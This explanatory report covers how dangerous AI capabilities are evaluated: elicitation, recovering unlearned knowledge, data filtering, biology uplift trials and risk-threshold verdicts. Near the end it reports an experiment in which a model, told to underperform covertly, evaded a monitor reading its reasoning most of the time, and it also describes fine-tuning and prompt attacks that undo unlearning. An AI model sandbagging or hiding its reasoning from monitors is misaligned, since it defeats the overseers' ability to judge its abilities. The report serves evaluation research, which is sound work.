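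Rare successes also matter if outsiders can train the model, because there is evidence that a model's chance of succeeding within several attempts predicts how well it will do after reinforcement learning. Building on this evidence, Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026), in *TailSFT*, changed the fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model so that it more often solved math and coding problems within 16 attempts. After reinforcement learning, its success rate on a single attempt was up to 4 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. Evaluators should therefore report one success in 100 attempts rather than round it down to zero.

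### Whether evaluators can do better than attackers

Barnett and Thiergart allow that evaluators' failures could show a limit on what people can get from a model, provided the evaluators are better than attackers at drawing out its abilities. If evaluators have tried everything an attacker could try, with better access, and still failed, the attacker will probably fail too. Evaluators might get this advantage from a version of the model that doesn't refuse, or from permission to fine-tune it.

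Evaluators' advantage shrinks if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them. Barnett and Thiergart expect evaluators to outperform amateurs but perhaps not governments with large budgets and specialist staff. They don't think current evaluations meet the condition.

A common reply is that evaluators can't keep up with users even when the weights are secure. A small team may have a few weeks to test a model before release, while a popular model may have millions of users for years afterwards. Those users will try prompts and scaffolds the team never thought of, and only one user has to find a method that works and share it. The calculation above seems to support this reply, since evaluators can't make 100 attempts for every one the public makes.

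However, the calculation assumes that both sides have the same success rate. Suppose that ordinary prompts succeed 0.1 percent of the time and that fine-tuning would raise this to 20 percent (invented figures again). Evaluators who make 3,000 attempts with ordinary prompts will see no successes about 5 percent of the time. With the fine-tuned model, 30 attempts will all fail only about 0.1 percent of the time. Better access can therefore make up for having far fewer attempts, but only where fine-tuning works. Better access also can't account for a scaffold that somebody invents after the test, so a reassuring result becomes weaker evidence over time.

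None of this helps much with the risk that a model acts on its own. As Barnett and Thiergart point out, a model might use abilities that no evaluator had managed to draw out, so it isn't enough for evaluators to draw out more than human attackers could.

### Knowledge that is missing and knowledge that is hidden

Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. It is a useful test case because researchers know the model once had that knowledge. When the model then fails questions it used to answer, it may have lost the information, or it may still contain the information but no longer express it. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, observe that many methods work by making particular answers less probable, which doesn't necessarily remove the knowledge behind them.

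Researchers can retrain the model on the facts it seems to have forgotten and measure how quickly its score recovers. But retraining also teaches the model those facts, and nobody knows how fast the score must recover to show that the model still had them before retraining.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, solve this problem by retraining on related but different facts. One of their datasets pairs 20th-century events with the years they happened. They make a model unlearn all the dates, retrain it on four fifths of them and test it on the rest. Knowing the year of one event reveals almost nothing about the year of another, so retraining can undo a general tendency to withhold dates but can't supply the dates in the test. If the model gets those right, they must still have been in its weights.

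Under their strict definition, an unlearning method has removed a fact only if the weights would have come out the same, apart from random variation, had the fact been different. If a method has removed the World Health Organization's founding year, for example, nothing in the weights should reveal that it was 1948 rather than 1949.

They tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, using the dates, questions on academic subjects, and WMDP questions filtered to reduce overlap. In each case, they retrained on 628 questions and tested on 157 others. The unlearned models reached at least 88 percent of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. Guessing on these multiple-choice questions would score well above zero on this measure but far below 88 percent, so most of the information had survived unlearning.

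Deeb and Roger also used randomly generated birthdays, which no model could have known. After retraining on some of the birthdays, a model that had never learned any of them scored at most 31.2 percent on the rest, not much better than guessing. They then taught a model the birthdays and trained it to hide some but not others. Its accuracy on the hidden ones fell to 35 percent, and retraining quickly brought it back to 83 percent.

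However, when Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays by fine-tuning and then made it unlearn them all, two of the three unlearning methods kept the recovered accuracy below 35 percent of the original model's. They suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which makes the changes easier to reverse. An unlearning method that passes a test on newly taught facts may therefore still fail to remove knowledge from pre-training.

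A model that doesn't recover the facts may still contain them. If each fact is hidden in a different part of the network, retraining on some might not recover the others. The test also needs facts that are independent of one another, so Deeb and Roger say it can't be used for a skill such as programming, where practice on some problems helps with the rest. For the same reason, an evaluator could use the test to check whether a model still contains particular facts about dyes, but not whether it has lost the skill of troubleshooting a failed experiment.

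### Later tests of unlearning

Prompting can fail to reveal knowledge that retraining recovers. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), researchers couldn't recover a model's forgotten knowledge with several prompting methods or by storing its weights less precisely, but they could by retraining it. An evaluator who used only prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

In other cases, an ordinary follow-up question is enough. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, asked models four-option WMDP biology questions. If the first answer was wrong, they told the model so, removed that option and asked again. In a separate test, they left all four options in place and recorded how often the model changed its wrong answer. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with three unlearning methods:

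| Version | First answer correct | Second answer correct after a wrong first one | Changed a wrong answer when told to try again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.9% | 48.9% | 99.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 25.0% | 67.5% | 58.1% |
| Negative preference optimization | 24.9% | 60.3% | 98.6% |
| RMU | 26.9% | 36.8% | 17.6% |
| Guessing | 25% | 33% | |

The first two of the three unlearned versions still had much of the knowledge, though all three seemed to lack it on their first answers. When those two chose again from the remaining three options, they picked the right one about twice as often as guessing would. The original model did worse on its second answers because it had already got the easier questions right.

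The third method, RMU, scrambles a model's internal activity on the subject it is meant to forget. The model's second answers were barely better than guessing, but it also rarely changed an answer when told that it was wrong. Pan and Wang think it may have become rigid rather than forgotten the subject. Deeb and Roger's retraining supports this explanation, because it recovered facts that RMU and other methods were meant to remove.

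Retraining can also fail because unlearning has damaged the whole model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that retraining restored 27 percentage points of accuracy after RMU and 30 after a variant of it. Some other models recovered very little, but their general behavior had already collapsed. Evaluators should therefore check that a model still performs well on harmless tasks before treating failed retraining as evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

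Newer unlearning methods may do better. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) presents one that, according to its developers, survives Deeb and Roger's test. In one example, the model still couldn't give a birth year after retraining. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes another that slows relearning more than older methods do, though it falls short of training a new model without the data.

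### Whether retraining teaches the answers

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that many of these tests may themselves reintroduce the knowledge. They fine-tuned a small model on multiple-choice questions about invented authors, then tested it on questions about other invented authors. The model was trained before the questions were written, so it couldn't have learned any of the answers, yet its accuracy on the unseen authors rose significantly. The questions evidently shared patterns that helped the model guess.

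Prompts can supply answers too. In one published test, researchers used a computer to search for a 100-token prompt that would restore a model's forgotten biology knowledge. Feng and colleagues calculate that such a prompt can carry about 1,500 bits of information, while encoding 55 percent of the answers to the roughly 1,300 test questions takes about 1,430 bits. The prompt might therefore have contained enough information to raise the score by itself. The calculation doesn't show that it did, but it means the higher score doesn't prove that the knowledge survived.

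Re-teaching can't easily explain every recovery. Feng and colleagues cite a model whose accuracy on biology questions fell from 64.4 to 29.9 percent after unlearning, then rose to 62.4 percent after training on five samples from outside the forgotten material, far too few to teach that much biology.

As with other fine-tuning, the best check is a comparison model that never learned the facts, like the one Deeb and Roger used in their birthday experiment. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) makes a similar comparison. Ideally, a model retrained from scratch without some content shouldn't produce it after fine-tuning on separate, harmless text, whereas models that have undergone unlearning tend to. For knowledge from pre-training, this check requires training a second model without that knowledge, which is expensive.

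### Models that never saw the information

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several such models, each with 6.9 billion parameters. Their strongest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a biology blocklist, or about 8 to 9 percent of the training documents. The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on WMDP's biology questions and about as well on unrelated subjects. (The researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On the full set, always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent.)

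They then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject, in 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added later. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid the later safeguards but didn't improve the filtered models' biology scores. We would expect this if the later safeguards hide information and filtering prevents the model from learning it.

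Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute this explanation in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They could make the difference in relearning speed disappear or reverse without changing what either model had learned. Slow relearning is therefore weaker evidence of missing information than it first appears. O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that 300 million tokens isn't much. Their fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two processors, and they think good training text would be harder for an attacker to obtain than computing power.

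A model that lacks information may still be able to use it when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and asked each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Adding a later safeguard made them worse at using the abstract, but no combination withstood both fine-tuning and a supplied abstract.

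O'Brien and colleagues point out that a user who can find the right text could read it without the model's help. This is a good reply for their questions, which were meant to be trivial for a nonexpert who had the abstract, but it is less convincing when the user has to apply a long technical paper to a failed experiment. In the dye example, a model that had never read about protein dyes might still find the fault if the student pasted in the manufacturer's manual. It might even work out the missing fact from other chemistry it had learned, a problem that *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) raises for unlearning.

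### How far a failing model is from the ability

Filtering training data is more effective in larger models by one measure. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual medical words and phrases out of the training text. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. It scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Filtering out whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to reducing training computation by a factor of about 30.

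But larger models also need proportionately less training to catch up. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, report that Rathi and Radford's filtered models matched the unfiltered ones after fine-tuning on less than 0.2 percent as many tokens as in pre-training, and that this percentage was lower for larger models. Developers may be able to increase the amount of training needed. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical knowledge and also actively suppressed it during pre-training. Their 1-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up as one with filtering alone.

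Marosi and Antal's experiments with chess help explain why catching up can take so little training. They trained models on chess games but gave them no training signal for moves made in reply to a check. One such model put about half of its probability on moves that ignored the check, so it would have failed a simple test of the rule. But among the legal replies, its most probable move matched the one played in the real game 64 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for a fully trained model and 30 percent by chance. The rest of its training had taught it most of what it needed to choose a good reply.

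When the researchers restored the missing signal, their chess models learned to escape from check with less than 1 percent of the training tokens that a new model needed, or 3.1 to 7.5 percent counting some preparatory training. They needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn an arbitrary rule of equal difficulty, so they had a head start on this particular skill, not just a general ability to learn quickly.

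The test score didn't reveal that head start. Marosi and Antal compared pairs of models that scored near the bottom on a missing skill to see which would need less training to acquire it. The models' scores predicted this correctly 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. A measure based on how well a similar model did with the missing data was right 85 percent of the time, but evaluators rarely have such a model for comparison. If outsiders will have a model's weights, evaluators should therefore measure how much training it takes to produce the ability, and repeat the measurement for each new model.

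## Testing whether people can do more with the model

A model's ability to do a task doesn't imply that a person can do it with the model, or vice versa. A model that can diagnose the student's blue tubes may still not help him if he rewashes the glassware in the same detergent. A person who can get past the steps where a model stalls may, with its help, finish a task that neither could finish alone.

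Uplift also depends on what people could do without the model. If 60 percent of students find the fault with a model's help and 55 percent find it with a search engine (invented figures), the uplift is only 5 percentage points, even if the model explains the chemistry perfectly.

### How an uplift trial works

In an uplift trial, researchers recruit people who resemble the users they worry about and randomly assign them to two groups. Both groups can use the internet, and one can also use the model. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group starts out much more skilled than the other. The control group needs the internet because a would-be attacker already has it. If the control group had nothing, the measured benefit of the model would include help that people could already find online.

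The result of a trial depends on who takes part. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university biology may gain more from a model than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Experts would mostly gain speed and breadth. A trial with novices therefore doesn't show how much a model would help a biology graduate.

Graders shouldn't know which group a person was in, since knowing could bias their marks. Participants will always know whether they have the model, because there is no placebo for a chatbot, and those in the control group may try less hard as a result.

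Researchers also have to choose between written plans and laboratory work. Plans take hours instead of months, and they can concern a real pathogen because nobody makes anything. But an expert has to guess whether each plan would work. Laboratory trials measure success directly, but for safety the participants have to work with harmless stand-ins.

Early trials tested written work. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI tested 100 participants and found at most a mild, statistically insignificant benefit from GPT-4. The research organization RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without a model.

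### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial so far. Its 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They got safety training and a goal for each task, but no protocol, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

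The 76 participants in the control group could use search engines, textbooks and videos, but firewalls blocked AI tools. The other 77 could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. Two coordinators collected the samples and shuffled the two groups' samples together, so the staff who measured them didn't know whose they were.

The five tasks together modeled the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks biologically unconnected. Before the trial, they chose completion of the three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus) as the main outcome.

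| Task | Succeeded with models | Succeeded with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people with models completed the core tasks, and five without them did. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant. The difference in success at growing cells came closest to significance, and the group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended regularly, that difference was significant, with 80 percent of those with models succeeding and 62 percent of those without. However, the researchers tested several outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, which weakens this evidence.

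The group with models also got further before failing. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the group with models completed the step. These 21 results depend on one another, since anyone who reached a late step had passed the earlier ones, but a separate analysis of each task also favored the group with models.

After seeing the results, the researchers fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that access to language models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability of any benefit was about 86 percent. The estimate depends on the assumption that the models' effects on different tasks are related, and it generalizes from only five tasks. For the whole core sequence, the same analysis gave a multiplier of 1.32, with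 an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

### When almost everyone fails

The difference between 5.2 percent and 6.6 percent doesn't show that the models were useless, because only nine of the 153 people succeeded. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut completion to about a quarter of what it would otherwise have been, or more than doubled it.

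Hong and colleagues had planned for far more successes. They chose the number of participants expecting 18.8 percent of the control group and 40.4 percent of the group with models to complete the core tasks. Only 6.6 percent of the control group did. They calculate that, at that rate, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have meant an increase to about 12 percent.

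Finding a modest effect at such low rates would take a much larger trial. By a standard formula, an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 to 13.2 percent requires about 250 people per group, and the same chance of detecting a ratio of 1.42 requires about 1,200. Each participant would need eight weeks of laboratory time, so nobody is likely to run a trial that large.

The trial gives a much better estimate of how many novices succeed with these models than of how much the models help. Four of 77 people succeeded, which is consistent with a true rate between about 2 and 13 percent. This is good evidence that most novices with mid-2025 models would not have completed the core tasks within eight weeks.

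Five people managed this work with only the internet for help, so the result isn't evidence that novices can't do it. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the tasks. Participants also didn't have to join the tasks into one continuous project, so completing them fell well short of making a virus from scratch.

### How well the participants used the models

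An uplift trial measures a model and its users together. If the users ask poor questions, the trial will underestimate what more skilled users could do with the model, much as a poor prompt lowers a benchmark score.

Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training in the use of language models before assigning the groups. The group with models then sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but some people barely used the models and one used 1.4 million tokens. About 40 percent never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a cell culture would often have been the easiest way to show what was wrong. (The true share may be smaller, because the count left out images that people sent to Claude.)

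People who used the models more weren't significantly better at growing cells. The researchers take this as evidence against the idea that more use simply leads to more success. But the result is imprecise, and participants chose how much to ask. Those who were struggling may have asked more, which would hide a real benefit. Researchers could settle the question by randomly assigning people to different amounts of training.

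Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models came to think the models had helped them less, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

A determined attacker could practice for longer than four hours and could use specialized tools built on top of the models, so Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

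### Studying how a model helps

Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory think uplift studies should focus less on statistical significance and more on how people use the models. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) describe a pilot with ten of the laboratory's employees, none of whom had worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1, and the other five only the internet. They had to insert a piece of DNA into harmless bacteria and get the bacteria to produce proinsulin, the protein from which the body makes insulin. The task took about three days, and each person could try it twice.

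| Outcome | With o1 | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Laboratory analysis confirmed the protein | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

If o1 made no difference, there would still be about a 26 percent chance of a gap in its favor at least as large as the one on first attempts. With five people per group, only a gap of four or more participants would be statistically significant. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the results don't show what either group could have done without that help.

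The observations were more informative. In early runs with a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, the model repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. o1 seemed to fix this, but its answers were so long that they slowed people down. A table of successes and failures would not have shown either problem. A developer could use both observations to decide which kinds of help to restrict.

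Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that people and settings vary too much for formal hypothesis tests to make sense here. They prefer to record the number and type of mistakes at each stage, and recommend dividing a protocol into segments that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one. In Hong and colleagues' trial, by contrast, participants had to grow cells before they could attempt virus production, so many never showed whether they could produce virus.

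Their advice on task difficulty is harder to follow. They want a task that almost nobody in the control group can complete, because a model can't add much to a task that most people manage anyway. Hong and colleagues' core sequence met this requirement, but almost nobody with a model completed it either. A good task must also be feasible with the model, and researchers can't know whether a task meets both conditions before they run the trial.

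Their case for studying mechanisms is convincing when the goal is to design safeguards and better tests. It is less convincing for a developer deciding whether to release a model, because knowing how a model helps doesn't show how many people it would help. Their rule of thumb for sample size has the same weakness. For attackers who have a 1 percent chance of giving up after a failure, they suggest testing at least 100 people with the model, to catch successes that happen about 1 percent of the time. A group of 100 would still have no successes 37 percent of the time.

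### Twenty novices with Beam or Kimi K3

Reflection AI ran a trial before releasing Beam, its first model with publicly available weights. Twenty people without a background in science or engineering had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus in a laboratory. Ten could use only a pre-launch version of Beam, and the other ten could use only Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was already available. An expert marked each plan against 14 weighted criteria.

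Nine of the ten Beam users scored zero, as did eight of the ten Kimi K3 users. The average score was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3, but one Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85 percent of that group's total. Reflection AI saw slight evidence that Beam was safer than Kimi K3. Given the small sample and the outlier, however, it concluded that it could say only that neither model offers material uplift to novices.

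The comparison between the models depends almost entirely on one participant, who scored 56. If Beam and Kimi K3 were equally helpful, that score could just as easily have come from the Beam group, and Beam would then have had the higher average.

The trial didn't measure uplift directly, because nobody in it worked with only the internet. This hardly matters for the 17 people who scored zero, since a model can't have raised a score that is still zero. But the person who scored 56 might have written much the same plan with a search engine, or Kimi K3 might account for most of her score.

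Even the zeros support only a weak conclusion. If none of ten people writes a strong plan, the true share could still be as high as 26 percent, by the same calculation that evaluators use for repeated failures. If one in ten does, as with Kimi K3, it could be as high as 39 percent. Helping one novice in ten to write a strong plan would surely count as material uplift, and this trial can't rule that out for either model.

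The sample is therefore too small to draw a conclusion about material uplift. Reflection AI acknowledges that the estimates are uncertain and treats the trial as one piece of evidence among several. The trial does support the narrower claim that most people with this background don't get far in five hours with either model.

Refusals make the Beam result harder to interpret. In Reflection AI's own tests, Beam refused about 65 percent of BioTIER's dangerous prompts, while Kimi K3 refused at most 36 percent. If the pre-launch version behaved similarly, some Beam users may have scored zero because the model refused to help. As with other tests before an open-weight release, a trial like this should use a version that doesn't refuse.

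### Why people do worse than the benchmarks suggest

Beam and Kimi K3 both beat human experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, which makes the novices' results look strange:

| Test | Beam | Kimi K3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 61% | 60% | Median below 31% |
| Virology Capabilities Test (text only) | 52% | 50.5% | 21.1% |
| World-Class Biology | 37.9% | 47.9% | Mean below 14% |
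| Novices whose plans scored above zero | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | Not tested |

Reflection AI's participants only had to write, so the usual explanation, tacit knowledge, can't explain its result. That explanation is that models can supply the biology but can't teach a novice to handle a pipette or recognize a healthy cell. The models may have been unable to produce a full plan, they may have refused, or the participants may not have known what to ask for. Reflection AI could have distinguished these possibilities by having each model write plans without a human and marking them against the same criteria.

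In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices with models, novices with only the internet, and models working alone. They gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with 2025 models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the models often did better alone than with a novice.

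Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that novices using models scored 28 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, while the latest models alone scored 55 to 61 percent. This comparison exaggerates the gap because the novices had older models. The leading model's score of 43.8 percent on an earlier version of the test is a fairer comparison, though it is still well above 28 percent.

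A novice who simply copied a good model's answers should have matched its score. The participants must have asked worse questions, chosen weaker models or overruled correct answers. None of this involves laboratory skill, so part of the gap comes from how people use models. (The comparison isn't perfectly even. On one set of tasks, for example, the researchers gave the novices a key scientific paper that the models had to find for themselves.)

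The laboratory results are also hard to explain by tacit knowledge alone. Growing cells requires sterile technique and a trained eye, so Hong and colleagues had expected novices to find it hard. Yet 55 percent of the control group managed it, and it was the task where models seemed to help most. Models didn't help with assembling DNA. Much of the difficulty there was choosing the right fragments and reagents, and the researchers found that models often suggested the wrong ones. People with models ordered their first materials sooner than the control group but ordered the correct materials at about the same rate.

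Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reach a similar conclusion in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a SecureBio and RAND analysis of that trial's transcripts. They found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior researchers, told Hindustan Times that the models' answers often "looked plausible but were wrong".

Wrong advice does more damage to novices than to experts, who can spot many of the errors. A model can beat virologists on difficult benchmark questions and still get half of them wrong. Benchmark questions also supply the relevant details, which a novice may leave out when asking the model for help. A laboratory project, moreover, needs many correct answers in a row.

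The evidence therefore suggests that the models helped so little with assembling DNA mainly because they gave wrong advice that novices couldn't recognize as wrong. The reason is less clear for the other tasks. Both groups' preference for YouTube suggests that demonstrations convey something that text doesn't, and producing virus may depend more on manual skill than growing cells does. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak argue from their own and colleagues' laboratory experience that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational skills. If they are right, inexperience offers less protection than many people assume, but their claim is an expert judgment that no trial has tested directly.

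### What to expect from newer models

Uplift could grow as models give better advice if wrong advice was the main obstacle in 2025, but better models would change little if the main obstacle was poor manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the advice has improved. In their comparison, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method for joining them, while a 2026 model got both right.

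More accurate advice doesn't guarantee that more novices would succeed, since they would still have to ask for it, follow it and carry out the work. As of November 2026, no laboratory trial with models released that year appears to have been published. Reflection AI says its own laboratory trials of more capable models are at an early stage. Hong and colleagues' estimate of 1.42 is therefore the best available figure for models from mid-2025, and is probably too low for current ones.

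Trials will always lag behind the models. Marshall and colleagues point out that trials are expensive, slow and ethically constrained, so they can't replace tests of the models themselves. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest running a few large trials, finding exactly where models helped or misled people, and turning those moments into tests for every new model. The transcripts from Hong and colleagues' trial could be used for such a test. An evaluator could give a new model the questions participants asked about assembling DNA, keeping any vague wording, and have experts check whether a novice who followed the answers would have ordered the right materials.

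## Reaching a verdict on a risk threshold

By the end of testing, evaluators may have high scores on written questions, a half-finished agent task, a few experts' opinions and an uplift trial too small to be conclusive. The developer then has to decide whether the model has reached a capability threshold. Averaging the results would be a mistake, since a model can be excellent at four skills and useless at a fifth that the harmful task requires.

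How to combine the results depends on how the threshold is worded. If a model must have several abilities at once to reach it, convincing evidence that one is missing outweighs any number of good scores on the others. If the threshold lists alternatives, one convincing success on any of them is enough to reach it.

### Shown, ruled out or not ruled out

Evaluators can conclude that an ability is *shown* when the model has succeeded at a task close to the one in the threshold, without cheating and without help that the threshold excludes. Failures on other tests hardly matter, unless the threshold requires breadth. For example, breaking into one system doesn't meet a threshold that requires breaking into many.

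To conclude that an ability is *ruled out*, evaluators need to see the model fail at something the harmful task requires. They should test a version of the model that doesn't refuse, with elicitation good enough that a capable model would probably succeed. Even then, the verdict covers only the users and methods that the evaluators considered.

In all other cases, the ability *cannot be ruled out*. This may mean that the model did alarmingly well on tests that stop short of the real task, or that the tests were too weak to show anything. A developer that tests carelessly will reach this verdict every time, so a reader needs to know which is the case.

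### How far one failed test should move the estimate

Suppose evaluators start out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that a model has some dangerous ability, perhaps because the previous model fell just short. A model without the ability fails their test 98 percent of the time. A model with the ability fails 30 percent of the time, because their elicitation is imperfect. (All of these numbers are invented.) If the model fails, the probability that it has the ability falls to

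0.2 × 0.3 / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.98),

or about 7 percent. If better elicitation cuts the capable model's failure rate to 5 percent, the same calculation gives about 1.3 percent.

| How often a capable model fails | Probability of the ability after a failure | Probability of the ability after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7% | 90% |
| 5% | 1.3% | 92% |

Better elicitation barely changes what evaluators learn from a pass, but it makes a failure much stronger evidence that the model lacks the capability. If missing a dangerous capability is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should add safeguards whenever the probability that the model has the capability is above about 2 percent. That probability is still above the cutoff after a failure under weaker elicitation, but below it after a failure under better elicitation, so the developer should add safeguards in the first case but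 not the second.

The result also depends on the evaluators' starting probability. If that was 50 percent, a failure on the better test still leaves it at about 5 percent.

### Tests that fail together

Suppose the model fails three tests, and a capable model would fail each of them 30 percent of the time. If the evaluators treat the tests as independent and multiply the failure rates, the probability that the model is capable drops from 20 percent to 0.7 percent. But the three failures may share a single cause, as repeated failures at one task can, such as a harness that discards the model's notes. In that case, the probability drops only to about 7 percent, as it would after one failure.

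Real tests usually fall between these extremes. If a capable model that has failed one test fails each later one 80 percent of the time, three failures leave a probability of about 5 percent. Before counting another result, evaluators should ask how surprising it would be given the results they already have. This applies to high scores too, because leaked answers can inflate the scores on all three tests. A written test, an agent task and a trial with people are more useful together than three written tests because they have different weaknesses.

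### OpenAI's precautionary ratings

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a High model can meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry in July 2025, and GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. It had no definitive evidence that either system, then about to launch, had reached the threshold, but it judged the possibility serious enough to add the safeguards anyway. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) describes a similar decision about Claude Opus 4, which the company released with stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people acquire biological weapons.

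OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows in more detail how such a rating comes about. OpenAI ran four written tests of laboratory troubleshooting and set an "indicative threshold" for each from the scores of human experts. It then counted refusals as correct answers, which gives the highest score the model could have had:

| Test | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct | Indicative threshold |
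|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Published protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Unpublished protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI concluded that it should "precautionarily" treat the model as High. On the 60-question tacit knowledge test, Astra answered 38 questions correctly and refused 16. Without the adjustment for refusals, it would have missed that test's threshold and passed only two of the four.

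Astra's passes on three of the four tests are limited evidence, because all four use written questions about much the same skill, and OpenAI thinks two of the three it passed may be too easy to distinguish current models. None of the tests measures whether a novice could do the work. OpenAI relied on judgement for that question, and acknowledges that laboratory uplift studies could still change the conclusion.

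For the Critical threshold in biology, OpenAI asked whether Astra could help an expert develop a highly dangerous *new* threat, or complete the whole process without human help. OpenAI used four tests of biological prediction, three of them based on unpublished experiments, and Astra fell short on all four. On a test of predicting how well coronaviruses enter cells, it scored 0.42 against a threshold of 0.75. A helpful-only version scored 0.45. OpenAI concluded that the model didn't need to be treated as Critical.

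This is closer to ruling the ability out, but the thresholds are uncertain. OpenAI says they were difficult to set, and based most of them on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. The helpful-only version also did worse than ordinary Astra on one test of protein function, so its scores can't be treated as the upper limit of the model's ability.

A retired fifth test shows that some failures are weak evidence of incompetence. Astra had to find the one protein in a set of five that would bind to a target, without being told that there was only one. It scored zero. Picking a single protein at random would have succeeded 20 percent of the time, so the score probably reflects how Astra approached the task more than what it knows about proteins.

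The verdict also assumes that Astra was trying to succeed. When OpenAI instructed it to underperform on WMDP, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the deliberate mistakes. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that chose to underperform covertly. The experiment doesn't show that Astra has ever underperformed without being told to, but even a small chance of deliberate failure matters when a verdict rests on failures. In the invented example, a 5 percent chance that a capable model would fail on purpose, whatever the elicitation, raises the final probability from 1.3 to 2.4 percent.

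### Astra and the Critical cyber threshold

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached this level. The model was still in development, and OpenAI based its verdict on a few days of preliminary evaluations and on expert assessments. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and it continued testing the model.

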